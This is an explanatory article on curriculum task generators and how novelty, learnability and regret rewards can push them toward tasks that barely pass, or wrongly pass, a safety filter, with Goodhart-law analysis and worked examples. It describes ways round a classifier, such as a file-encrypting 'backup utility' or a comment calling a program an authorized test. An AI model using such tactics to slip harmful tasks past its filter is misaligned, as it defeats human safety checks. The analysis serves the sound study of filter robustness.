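# Task generators that optimize against their own safety filters

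## How does a filtered task generator work?

A task generator is a model or search process that invents tasks for another AI system to train on. Researchers build generators because people write training tasks slowly, and because the system being trained soon masters any fixed set. The tasks may be mazes for a simulated robot, mathematics problems, or short programs whose output a language model has to predict. The system that trains on them is called the *solver* (or the student, agent or protagonist in some papers). Often a *filter* decides which of the generator's tasks the solver may train on. The filter can be a rule, a trained classifier or a language model acting as judge.

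Suppose a company trains a coding model on tasks written by a second model, the generator. The generator earns reward when a task differs from earlier ones and the coding model solves it on some attempts but not all. A classifier checks every task and discards those it judges would teach the coding model to write malware. A request to sort a list passes this filter but earns almost no reward, because the coding model always solves it. A request for ransomware would be new and hard, but the classifier blocks it. The generator might instead request a backup utility that walks through a directory tree, encrypts every file and deletes the originals. This task is also new and hard, and it may well pass. If it does, the reward makes similar requests more likely in the next round. Rewards of this kind could therefore drive a generator towards tasks that barely pass its filter, or that the filter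 passes by mistake.

A generator can learn to get past its safety filter without intending to or knowing that the filter exists, because each training update raises the probability of whatever earned reward. How much this happens in real systems is uncertain. No known study measures the effect directly for a safety filter, so the argument relies on theory, on experiments with filters for other properties (whether a task works, whether an answer is right), and on safety tests of models trained on self-generated tasks.

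### One turn of the curriculum loop

The generator, filter and solver run in a repeated cycle called the *curriculum loop*. In the coding example, the generator might start a cycle by proposing 100 tasks. The classifier gives each task a harm score between 0 and 1 and rejects those above 0.5, which leaves 90. The solver attempts each remaining task eight times, and unit tests mark the attempts. The system uses these marks and a comparison with earlier tasks to score how useful each task was for training. It then trains the solver on its attempts and updates the generator using the usefulness scores, so both have changed slightly when the next cycle starts.

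The tasks with a harm score of exactly 0.5 make up the *filter boundary*. The filter either accepts a task or rejects it, so a backup utility that scores 0.48 enters training on the same terms as a sorting exercise that scores 0.01. A *false pass* is a task that the filter accepts even though it is unsafe or, if the filter checks for something other than safety, broken or wrong. Some tasks near the boundary are false passes, but many tasks at 0.48 are harmless. False passes can also be far from the boundary, because a classifier may give a score of 0.01 to a kind of attack that was absent from its training data.

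In some systems, the filter runs after the solver has attempted the task. One example is POET, which Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. It evolves obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and keeps only those on which the walker's return (its total reward) falls between 50 and 300. Courses outside this range are too hard or too easy to be worth training on. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) note in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* that the designers set the range by hand.

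### Novelty, learnability and regret

Three scores recur in this literature, and most generators work towards one of them or a mixture.

*Novelty* measures how different a task is from those already in an archive. The usual formula, as *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) gives it, is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(\varphi(x), \varphi(v_i)),$$

where $\varphi$ turns an item into a numerical description and $v_1,\dots,v_k$ are its $k$ nearest neighbours. If a new task lies at distances 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 from its three nearest neighbours, its novelty is 0.4. The formula comes from evolutionary search, where it compares the behaviour of candidate solutions. POET applies it to the environments themselves, with five neighbours.

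*Learnability* is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the solver's success rate on a task. If the solver makes eight attempts, two successes give a score of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, four give the maximum of 0.25, and none or eight give zero. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) justifies the product as an expected improvement, because $p$ is the chance that the solver has a successful attempt to learn from and $1-p$ is the room left for improvement. The product is also the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome, so the tasks on which the solver is least consistent score highest.

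*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) uses "learnable" in a broader sense. It defines a stream of artifacts as learnable if an observer who has seen more of it predicts later items better, and as novel if less predictable items always lie ahead. Both properties describe a whole stream relative to an observer, whereas $p(1-p)$ scores one task for one solver.

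*Regret* is the gap between the best achievable return on a task and the return that the solver gets:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta) = U(\pi^*_\theta,\theta) - U(\pi,\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the task, $\pi$ is the solver's current policy (its rule for choosing actions), $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best possible policy for that task, and $U$ is the expected return. If the best policy would get 0.9 and the solver gets 0.3, regret is 0.6. If the best policy would get 0 and the solver also gets 0, regret is 0.

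### Generators for simulated environments

That last property is why regret became popular. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to generate mazes suited to the solver's current ability. Placing blocks at random rarely produces a maze-like layout. A generator that minimizes the solver's return does worse, because the surest way to do that is to wall off the goal. The method, PAIRED, adds a second agent, the antagonist, which tries the same maze. The generator's reward is the antagonist's best return minus the solver's average return. On an impossible maze both agents get nothing, so the generator gets nothing too. To get a positive reward, it has to find mazes that the antagonist can solve and the solver cannot yet, and those mazes have to become more complex as the solver improves.

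PAIRED trains its generator by reinforcement learning, whereas Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), introduced by Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), has no trained generator. PLR samples levels (concrete settings of an environment) at random, estimates how much the solver could still learn from each, and replays the promising ones more often, but it does not create levels itself. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes a version in which a fixed-size buffer holds the high-scoring levels, and the chance of replaying a level depends on its rank in the buffer and how long ago the solver last saw it. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) calls PLR a "fast-adapting curation mechanism", in contrast to the slower generator in PAIRED.

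ACCEL, from Parker-Holder and colleagues, adds mutation. It takes a level from the buffer, makes a few random edits such as adding or removing a block, and keeps the result if its estimated regret exceeds a threshold. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL quickly produces intricate mazes. On the walker's terrain, it reached complexity comparable to POET's with less than 0.05% of the environment interactions.

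All three methods must estimate regret, since nobody knows the best policy for an arbitrary level, and the estimates can be poor. Rutherford and colleagues collected 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task, spread evenly over the range of success rates, and compared two common regret estimates with the solver's actual results. One had no correlation with learnability and a slight correlation with success rate. The other correlated weakly with learnability and was so noisy that levels the solver had already mastered also scored high. A filtered generator may therefore rely on two imperfect measures, a score that approximates training value and a filter that approximates safety or soundness.

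In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) designed a regret estimate that finds harder levels but can also give high scores to unsolvable ones, because the solver's own value estimates are sometimes too optimistic. To filter these out, they set the score to zero for any level the solver has never solved. They also explain why trained generators have generally done worse than replay methods: the generator makes many choices but receives a single reward for the finished level, so it gets little information about which choices mattered. Their own generator builds the level while the solver explores it and gets more frequent rewards, and it matches or beats replay methods. Weak optimization by older trained generators is therefore weak evidence about newer ones, which may optimize harder against their filters.

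### A language model that sets its own exercises

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same language model as generator and solver. The model starts with one trivial program, a function that returns its input, and no human-written exercises. It writes a program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program on the input to get the output. This gives three kinds of exercise: predicting the output from the program and input, finding an input that gives a certain output, and reconstructing the program from example inputs and outputs. Because the interpreter computes the results, the system can mark answers without a human or a second model.

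Each proposal must pass three checks. The program must run without error and return something. It must avoid 15 forbidden Python modules and functions, a check that Zhao and colleagues call "program safety". It must also be deterministic, which the system tests by running it twice. A proposal that fails any check counts as a formatting error and earns −1. The filter's result is therefore part of the generator's reward, though other arrangements are possible.

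For a proposal that passes, the model attempts the exercise eight times. The reward is one minus the success rate, except that it is zero if every attempt fails. An exercise solved once therefore earns the highest reward, 0.875, while one solved four times earns 0.5. This favours harder exercises than the moderate difficulty that Zhao and colleagues describe. If the reward were $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate, the exercise solved four times would score higher.

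To encourage novelty, the prompt includes six of the model's past exercises and an instruction to write something different. Zhao and colleagues also tried rewarding novelty directly, measured as the average edit distance between the new program and the examples in the prompt, but saw no significant difference in performance. The full system improved the coding and mathematics scores of 7-billion-parameter models, though some runs with a Llama model also produced reasoning that the researchers found worrying.

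### A generator followed by a filter

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) separates the parts more clearly. It generates tasks for a simulated R2D2 robot that can roll, turn and jump.

The loop starts with an archive of three task descriptions. The system picks a task from the archive at random, retrieves the tasks most similar to it, and shows them to a language model, noting which ones the robot learned and which it failed. The language model proposes the next task in plain English. Another language-model step turns the description into Python code for a physics simulator, including the reward and a function that tests for success. If the code does not run, the system sends the error message back to a language model to fix the code, up to five times.

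A second model, the "model of interestingness", then filters the new task. It compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and judges whether it is novel, surprising or worthwhile. If not, the system discards the task and generates another. Otherwise, the robot trains on it. The system archives the task as a success if the robot learns it. Tasks the robot doesn't learn are revised and tried again, up to a maximum number of attempts, and then archived as failures. In one run that Faldor and colleagues show in detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the filter rejected only 1.

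All later steps depend on the success test, which a language model wrote together with the environment. Fifty human participants watched videos of the robot and agreed with the test's results 72.7% of the time. One published task shows how a test can be wrong. The robot has to knock over a tower of one-metre blocks until none rests on another, and the code registers success once the heights of the highest and lowest blocks differ by no more than one metre. The heights of two stacked blocks differ by about one metre, so the test could pass while one block still rests on another.

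The task generator's prompt also includes an instruction that designs "pose no harm to humans and align with human values and ethics", but no separate step in the loop checks whether a task follows it.

### How feedback reaches the generator

These systems feed information back to the generator in three ways. Training can change its weights, selection can decide which tasks stay in an archive, and the system can put past tasks in its prompt.

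| System | Source of new tasks | Weights | Selection | Prompt examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | trained generator | yes | no | no |
| PLR | random sampling | no | yes, for replay | no |
| ACCEL | random edits of surviving levels | no | yes | no |
| Absolute Zero | language model that is also the solver | yes | valid tasks only | yes |
| OMNI-EPIC | language model with fixed weights | no | yes | yes |

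Changing the weights has the broadest effect because it alters every later proposal, whatever the prompt contains, and small changes accumulate over hundreds of steps. In Absolute Zero, the penalty for rejection also carries information about the filter, since each −1 makes the generator less likely to propose that kind of program again.

Selection has a weaker effect, and its strength depends on how the generator uses the levels it keeps. In PLR, a kept level gets more training time, but the next random level is no more likely to resemble it. In ACCEL, new levels are made from the kept ones. A level that wrongly passes a faulty check can therefore produce others like it, and if those pass too, the search moves step by step into the region where the check fails.

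Examples influence the generator through imitation and contrast only while they are in the prompt, but their effect can still be large. When Faldor and colleagues reran OMNI-EPIC with examples drawn uniformly from the archive instead of the most similar ones, the robot learned 5 tasks instead of 16. When they withheld the failed tasks, it learned 7, and the generator kept proposing close variants of tasks that had already failed. These counts come from individual runs, so they give only a rough estimate of the effect.

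OMNI-EPIC trains no generator weights, and tasks that its filter discards never enter the archive, so the generator gets no direct signal about what the filter rejects. It receives only tasks that passed, including any that the filter should have rejected, and these can then serve as models for later proposals. This design should put less pressure on the filter than Absolute Zero, where every verdict feeds a weight update. This is an inference from the design, since neither team measured that pressure.

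In Absolute Zero, the generator's prompt seems to have mattered more to the quality of the resulting solver than the reward for proposing tasks. The model's average benchmark score fell from 46.8 to 45.4 when Zhao and colleagues removed the proposal reward and trained it only as a solver. The score fell to 43.8 when they instead kept the reward but replaced the prompt's changing examples with a fixed prompt. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the reward's effect, because the generator and solver share weights, so training the solver also changed the generator. Benchmark scores also don't measure how close the proposed tasks came to the filter's boundary.

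### What a filter checks

Filters also differ in purpose. A *validity* filter checks whether a task works, such as whether the code runs, the maze has a way out, or the answer is always the same. A *quality* filter checks whether a valid task is worth the solver's time, as POET's range of returns and OMNI-EPIC's model of interestingness do. A *safety* filter checks whether using the task could cause harm, either while it runs or through what the solver learns from it.

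The labels in papers do not always match these purposes. Absolute Zero's "program safety" check protects the computer that runs the programs. It blocks modules that can start other processes, along with harmless ones such as *calendar*. A function that breaks a simple cipher needs none of the blocked modules, so it would pass the check, which does not assess whether the solver should learn that skill.

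False passes are easiest to find for validity, because someone can run the program again or search the maze for a path. Quality is harder to define, but a poor task is often easy to recognize. In one variant of Absolute Zero, the model had to write programs that build on earlier ones, and a filter removed any program that left out the required functions. The model often wrote a program that called the earlier function and returned its result unchanged. The developers could see from the code that such a program met the rule without adding difficulty.

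The score also catches some mistakes that a validity filter misses. If a broken task is unsolvable, the solver fails every attempt and the task scores zero under $p(1-p)$, Absolute Zero's reward and true regret, so the generator gains nothing by proposing more like it. But if the safety filter misses a harmful task, nothing else in the loop penalizes it. For example, writing ransomware that encrypts files correctly is a well-posed programming exercise. If the solver succeeds on two of eight attempts, the task gets a learnability score of 0.19, the same as a harmless exercise of equal difficulty.

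## Why would tasks pile up just inside the filter's boundary?

When reward is still rising with hazard at the filter's threshold, tasks gather there even if the filter is perfect, because the highest-reward task it allows is one it only just allows. If the filter makes mistakes, selecting accepted tasks for high reward also tends to select ones it should have rejected. Neither effect occurs if reward peaks well inside the permitted region.

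### A perfect filter

Let $r(x)$ be the reward for task $x$, $f(x)$ its filter score, with higher scores for more hazardous tasks, and $T$ the threshold. The generator's problem is

$$\max_x \; r(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) \le T.$$

Suppose $f$ measures hazard exactly. In the coding example, a generator might arrive at the encrypting backup utility through a series of small changes to an ordinary one. If each change makes the task newer and harder, it raises both the reward and the filter score. The generator gains until the next change would take the score past $T$, so the best task it can submit is at the threshold.

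The Lagrange condition states this in general. If $r$ and $f$ are smooth, then at the best task $x^*$

$$\nabla r(x^*) = \lambda \nabla f(x^*), \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\,(f(x^*) - T) = 0.$$

Here $\nabla r$ is the direction of change that raises reward fastest, and $\nabla f$ is the direction that raises the filter score fastest. The last equation leaves two possibilities. If $\lambda$ is zero, no small change to the task would raise its reward, even without the filter. If $\lambda$ is positive, the task is exactly on the threshold, and any small change that raised its reward would also raise its filter score. The value of $\lambda$ is the extra reward the generator could get per unit increase in the threshold. For example, when reward equals hazard and $T$ is 0.5, the best task has a hazard of 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 1, so moving the threshold to 0.51 raises the best reward by 0.01.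 *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) calls a constraint *active* at a point exactly on its limit and *inactive* otherwise.

Real generators produce many tasks, so the effect is a matter of degree. Suppose possible tasks are spread evenly across hazards from 0 to 1, and training makes the generator propose a task of hazard $h$ with probability proportional to $e^{kh}$. A larger $k$ means training favours reward more strongly. If the filter rejects tasks with hazard above 0.5, the share of passing tasks with hazard between 0.45 and 0.5 is 10% when $k$ is 0, about 40% when $k$ is 10, and about 92% when $k$ is 50.

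The best engineering design is often on a constraint boundary. A designer who wants the lightest aircraft wing removes material until the wing is about to break. Tian, Zuniga and colleagues (2024), in *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints*, examined nine real design problems, including a pressure vessel, a gear train and a welded beam, and found that the best design was on a constraint boundary in all nine. However, they studied physical limits, and they note that limits chosen by a user can leave the best design inside the boundary. A safety threshold is chosen by a user, so reward may not still be rising at a score of 0.5.

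A generator may also be too weak to reach the boundary. Schoenauer and Michalewicz argue in *Evolutionary Computation at the Edge of Feasibility* that evolutionary algorithms often did badly on constrained problems because they could not search the boundary precisely. On one problem with 20 variables, an earlier genetic algorithm reached values of about 0.76, while an algorithm restricted to the boundary got above 0.80 in every run. Generators that work by mutation, such as POET and ACCEL, could stop short of a filter's boundary for the same reason, though they aren't designed to look for it.

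### A filter that makes mistakes

*Reliability-Based Design Optimization with Equality Constraints* (Du and Huang, 2007) explains that optimization that ignores uncertainty pushes designs up to their constraints, where a small modelling error or manufacturing flaw can make them fail. Reliability-based methods instead require a design to meet each constraint with a chosen probability.

A small example shows how this works for a filter. Every task has a true hazard $h$, possible tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and tasks above 0.6 are unsafe. The filter's score is $h$ plus a normally distributed random error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The filter accepts scores below 0.5, which leaves a safety margin of 0.1. This filter is fairly good. It stops about 98% of unsafe tasks, and only about 1.7% of the tasks it accepts are unsafe.

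Now let reward equal $h$, and suppose the system keeps only the highest-reward task out of $N$ accepted ones. Every unsafe task here has a higher reward than every safe one, so the system keeps an unsafe task whenever the $N$ tasks include one. The chance of that is $1-(1-0.0167)^N$.

| Accepted tasks to choose from | Chance that the chosen task is unsafe | Median hazard of the chosen task |
|---|---|---|
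| 1 | 1.7% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 15% | 0.51 |
| 100 | 81% | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.73 |

The filter is the same in every row. Its errors are unrelated to hazard across all tasks, but related to it among the tasks it accepts. A task with a hazard of 0.3 passes with almost any error, so the average error among those that pass is only −0.01. A task with a hazard of 0.7 passes only if the error is below −0.2, which happens about 2% of the time, and the average error among those that pass is −0.24. Choosing the most hazardous accepted tasks therefore means choosing the tasks the filter underrated most.

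Auctions have a similar problem called the *winner's curse*, in which the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reports classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 in which the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some of the profit that theory predicted. The comparison with a filter isn't exact, because an auction selects on the mistaken estimate itself, while a generator's reward selects on something else. The filter's mistakes matter because they determine which tasks are available.

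A short search may reveal little of this. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) studies systems that draw $N$ answers to a question and submit one that a verifier accepts. It proves that the verifier's false acceptances can lower the success rate by at most $N$ times their average rate, so a system that draws few answers performs almost as if its verifier were perfect. A similar bound holds in the worked example, where the chance of choosing an unsafe task from 10 accepted ones can't exceed 10 × 1.7%, or 17%, which is close to the true 15%. By 60 tasks the bound has reached 100% and no longer limits the risk. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) proves a related result for difficult prompts, to which a model gives few acceptable answers. If the system submits the answer with the highest estimated reward, the chance of accepting a bad one rises with the number of answers drawn.

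So far the proposals have stayed the same, but a curriculum loop changes them too. Suppose that after some rounds of training, the generator proposes only tasks with hazards between 0.5 and 0.8, again spread evenly. The filter now rejects 87% of proposals, but 21% of the tasks it accepts are unsafe, up from 1.7%, even before the system chooses among them. An operator who watched only the rejection rate might conclude that the filter was working well.

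*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same shift for filters that check whether mathematical answers are right. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is

$$\Psi = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{\rho},$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance that the model answers correctly, $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and $\rho$ is the overall acceptance rate. Take a verifier that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, about 5% of accepted answers are wrong. If it is right 1% of the time, about 83% are. The paper's researchers also had human experts recheck accepted answers, and the false share was higher on problems that had taken more attempts. These results concern correctness, but the arithmetic is the same for a safety filter whose generator has moved towards unsafe tasks.

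### When nothing piles up

Suppose reward in the worked example instead peaks at a hazard of 0.3 and falls off equally on both sides. All safe tasks are within 0.3 of the peak and all unsafe ones are further away, so every safe task earns more reward than any unsafe one. The system keeps an unsafe task only if all $N$ accepted tasks are unsafe, which practically never happens when $N = 10$. Selection therefore makes the training set safer than the filter alone would. In the Lagrange condition, $\lambda$ is zero, and slightly loosening or tightening the threshold would not change the best task.

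If reward is independent of hazard, the unsafe share of chosen tasks stays at 1.7% however many tasks the system chooses from. The filter still makes mistakes, but selecting for reward doesn't favor the unsafe tasks it lets through.

Only data can show which of these cases resembles a real coding curriculum. Ransomware may be new and hard for the solver, but so are a great many harmless tasks, such as writing compilers, schedulers and database engines. If those tasks earn as much reward as the dangerous ones, reward need not rise towards the boundary. But the peak can move during training. Once the solver has mastered the tasks around a hazard of 0.3, they earn little reward, and the most rewarding tasks left may be closer to the threshold. An interior peak at the start of training is therefore weak evidence about where the peak will be later.

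### Near the boundary or far from it

Tasks can crowd the boundary without any unsafe ones getting through. With the perfect filter and a threshold of 0.5, a strong generator would put nearly all its tasks just below 0.5. They would all be safe, because harm starts at 0.6. The solver would get a narrow range of borderline tasks, which may or may not be good for it.

With the noisy filter, false passes are near the boundary too. A typical task chosen from 100 accepted ones has a true hazard of 0.64, and tasks with that hazard that pass the filter score about 0.46 on average. So a log of filter scores would show crowding below 0.5 in both cases. To tell safe borderline tasks from false passes, someone has to check the tasks by another method.

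False passes can also occur far from the boundary. Suppose that one proposal in a thousand is of a kind that the classifier does not recognize and scores at 0.01, whatever its hazard. If these tasks vary in hazard as much as the rest, they make up only 0.2% of accepted tasks, and a routine test of the filter could easily miss them. But they pass at any hazard up to 1, whereas ordinary false passes become very rare above a hazard of about 0.8. If reward again equals hazard, the chance that the chosen task is an unrecognized one is about 7% with 100 accepted tasks, 41% with 1,000 and 97% with 10,000. As the search became stronger, it would first find tasks that the filter slightly underrates and later find tasks that it does not recognize at all. Checking for scores near the boundary would then miss the chosen tasks, because they would score 0.01.

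Good accuracy on past data does not rule this out. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model of treatment results is accurate, stable and well calibrated, yet the treatment it ranks best has no benefit. The model's errors are in a region with little data, where they hardly affect its average accuracy, but optimization selects treatments from that region. The construction is artificial, but simple methods such as linear regression can make the same kind of error when the data have many dimensions. Programs and written tasks also vary in many ways, and a safety classifier is trained on few examples of most combinations of features.

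### Which Goodhart effects are involved?

In a *Goodhart effect*, a measure loses its value as a guide once some process optimizes against it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types. Its basic model resembles a filter, because a regulator who cannot observe the true goal admits every state whose score on a proxy passes a threshold.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If a measure equals the goal plus a random error, high values of the measure tend to reflect large errors as well as high values of the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are often better, but the tallest player available is seldom the best. The false passes near the boundary in the worked example are regressional, since ordinary noise produces them.

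*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection moves into a region where the measure and the goal no longer have their usual relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low at speeds above those it was designed for. A formula fitted to ordinary cases can fail in the same way, because terms too small to notice in those cases become important at the extremes. False passes far from the boundary are often of this type, as when the classifier has learned what known malware looks like and the generator finds an attack that looks different.

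In *causal* Goodhart, someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between measure and goal, as when a teacher alters grades without students learning more. A generator could similarly add a comment that describes an encrypting program as an authorized recovery test. If the classifier has learned to treat such comments as evidence of safety, the score falls but the program is just as dangerous. A task that wrongly passes this way could score anywhere below the threshold, depending on how much the comment lowers the score.

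In *adversarial* Goodhart, a second agent with its own goals selects among states, knowing that the regulator will then select by the metric. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, a quantity unrelated to the agent's goal across all states becomes related to it among the states the regulator admits. In the worked example, hazard and filter error are likewise unrelated overall but related among accepted tasks, although the generator has no information about the filter. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) concludes from earlier work that, in general, the gap between proxy and goal is a property of the proxy and does not depend on what the optimizer intends.

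Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a non-causal cobra effect, which requires less knowledge. A regulator adds an incentive tied to the metric, and the agent's own selection then makes the regressional or extremal errors worse. Absolute Zero's −1 for a rejected program is an incentive of this sort, while OMNI-EPIC has none. A capable generator might even model its filter deliberately. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) says this was not expected in its experiments because its language models were too weak for such strategies. It warns that its results might not hold for stronger models, and today's models are much stronger.

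When safe tasks crowd below a perfect filter's threshold, this is not a Goodhart effect of any type, because the score still measures hazard correctly.

### When does stronger optimization do harm?

The four types describe mechanisms but do not predict how much optimization is too much. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is an error, and study $G$ among the options with the highest $M$. They call the Goodhart effect *weak* if further optimization has no effect on $G$ and *strong* if it lowers $G$.

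If the error is independent of the goal, the outcome depends mainly on the error's *tail*, meaning how quickly very large errors become improbable. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that normal errors, which have a light tail, are almost harmless, because the correlation between measure and goal falls extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. With exponential errors and a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average goal value rises and then levels off. With power-law errors, which have a heavy tail, it rises, drops sharply, and eventually returns to its level without selection, because the options with the highest measured values are by then the ones with the largest errors.

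El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough limit for the harmful cases. If measure and goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% of options can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. In a simulation of a content recommender, they drew 100,000 candidate algorithms and scored each with a measure that had a 0.8 correlation with the true goal but underestimated how addictive the content was. The best candidate scored 56,539 on the true goal, while the candidate that ranked first on the measure scored 986. They suggest that feedback between an algorithm and its surroundings can itself create heavy tails. A curriculum loop has this kind of feedback, though nobody has shown that it gives filter errors a heavy tail.

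Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a similar division holds for selection above a threshold. Suppose a proxy reward is the sum of true value and an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavy tail, raising the threshold without limit leaves the true value no better than the average without selection. If the tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the true value grows without limit. The same difference appears when training penalises a policy for straying from its starting behaviour, a common safeguard for language models. Kwa and colleagues add that a bounded reward prevents the worst outcome.

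A safety filter with light-tailed errors can still fail under optimization pressure. In the worked example, the errors are normal and both hazard and reward are bounded, yet the system almost always chooses an unsafe task when it has 1,000 to choose from. The theorems concern an optimizer that maximizes an imperfect measure of the goal, whereas a generator that only has to get past a filter maximizes something else, which in the example is hazard. The optimization therefore works against safety from the start, and the filter's errors only determine how far it can go.

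The theorems apply more directly to a generator that earns reward for a low filter score, where the measure is the filter's estimate of safety. If the filter's errors are light-tailed and independent, pushing the score down should produce tasks that really are safer. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the lowest scores would mostly belong to tasks whose risk the filter had badly underestimated. A blind spot acts much like a heavy tail, since it produces rare but very large errors.

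Heavy tails can also protect the filter. Suppose reward is hazard plus an unrelated component, such as how unusual a task's wording is. If that component is normally distributed, strict enough selection still ends with the most hazardous tasks the filter accepts. If it has a heavy tail, the highest rewards go to tasks with very unusual wording and ordinary hazard, and the unsafe share falls back towards 1.7%. The generator would then be learning something fairly useless, but it would not be favoring tasks that the filter wrongly accepts.

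Most of this work assumes that the classifier's error is independent of the goal, and this is its weakest assumption. A safety classifier probably makes its largest errors on particular kinds of task, and these could well be the most dangerous kinds if dangerous examples are scarce in its training data. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the error's tail is thickest where the goal is worst, optimization can make the goal fall without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two cases. In the first, goal and error are both normal and the goal varies more than the error. The goal then keeps rising under optimization whatever the correlation between them. They call this *benign* because the goal still improves as the measure gradually stops being informative.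 In the second, the error has a heavy tail and its large values occur with low values of the goal. Optimization then drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is lighter, the reverse of what the results for independent errors would suggest. Predicting the effect of optimization therefore requires knowing which tasks the errors fall on as well as how heavy their tail is.

There is little evidence about the tails of real systems. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which score the quality of text, on tens of thousands of sampled sequences. The scores looked light-tailed in most tests, with one ambiguous result on random text. A search for sequences with unusually high scores found only modest gains. These results are mildly reassuring about reward models of that period, but the researchers expect errors in practice do depend on true quality. A trained task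 generator also searches differently from the random sampling and token-by-token search they used.

Several recent papers treat moderate optimization as useful and extreme optimization as dangerous. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the distinction between weak and strong effects to training general-purpose AI. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable optimizer of a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true goal. It also proves that, under certain conditions, a suitable proxy can still bring improvement if the optimizer's capability is limited enough, and calls this "Goldilocks' Law". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimization does not always reduce performance, but says that designers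 need to validate a proxy under the selection pressure it will face. In the worked example, a test on evenly spread tasks would correctly report that 1.7% of accepted tasks are unsafe, but the filter would also need a test on the tasks that the trained generator proposes and the system keeps.

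## Do novelty, learnability and regret push on the filter in different ways?

Novelty, learnability and regret push on the filter in different ways. Novelty favours tasks at the edge of what the filter allows. Learnability favours tasks that the solver can do but sometimes declines, and regret favours tasks on which an unsafe method earns more than a safe one. No known experiment compares the three rewards behind a safety filter, so these differences are inferred from the reward formulas. Experiments with mazes, mathematics problems and refusals support some of the steps in that inference.

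### Novelty and the edge of the permitted region

Suppose an archive holds five tasks with hazards of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45. A perfect filter has its threshold at 0.5, and novelty is the average distance to the two nearest tasks in the archive. A new task at 0.30 is 0.05 from the tasks on either side, so its novelty is 0.05. A task at 0.50 has neighbours on only one side, at distances of 0.05 and 0.15, so its novelty is 0.10. As the archive fills, tasks at the threshold become some of the most novel ones left. A task with no hazard also scores 0.10, because novelty rewards every edge of the permitted region equally.

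When tasks can differ in more ways, a larger share of the permitted tasks lies near the edge of what is permitted. If the permitted tasks formed a ball in $n$ dimensions, the outer 5% of its radius would contain a share $1-0.95^n$ of its volume. That is about 10% in two dimensions, 64% in 20 and 99% in 100. Once the generator had covered the middle, nearly all the remaining new tasks would be near the surface. But the safety filter may form only a small part of that surface. Other parts would be limits such as the longest program the solver can read, and a task near one of those could be harmless.

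A generator also does not have to stay at the edge. Once the task at 0.50 is in the archive, another at 0.49 has a novelty of only 0.025, so tasks that fill gaps in the interior earn more reward. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* shows this movement in a toy problem, a maze and a simulated robot arm. After novelty search reached the limits of what was possible, it returned to thinly covered areas inside them. A variant that rewarded distance from the whole explored area went to the border and stayed there. The return inward depended on an up-to-date archive. When the researchers restarted the maze and arm searches with a frozen archive, the candidates covered much less of the space. A task generator with an outdated archive might likewise keep earning reward for the same tasks near the threshold.

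A filter that makes mistakes adds a stronger pull toward unsafe tasks. Because it rejects most unsafe tasks, the archive holds few of them, and any that pass score high on novelty. With the original five tasks in the archive, a task at hazard 0.7 that passes by mistake has a novelty of 0.30, three times that of a task at the threshold. The next unsafe task also scores high, because the region around it is still nearly empty. The novelty reward is therefore largest for the filter's worst mistakes, provided that the distance between tasks reflects their hazard.

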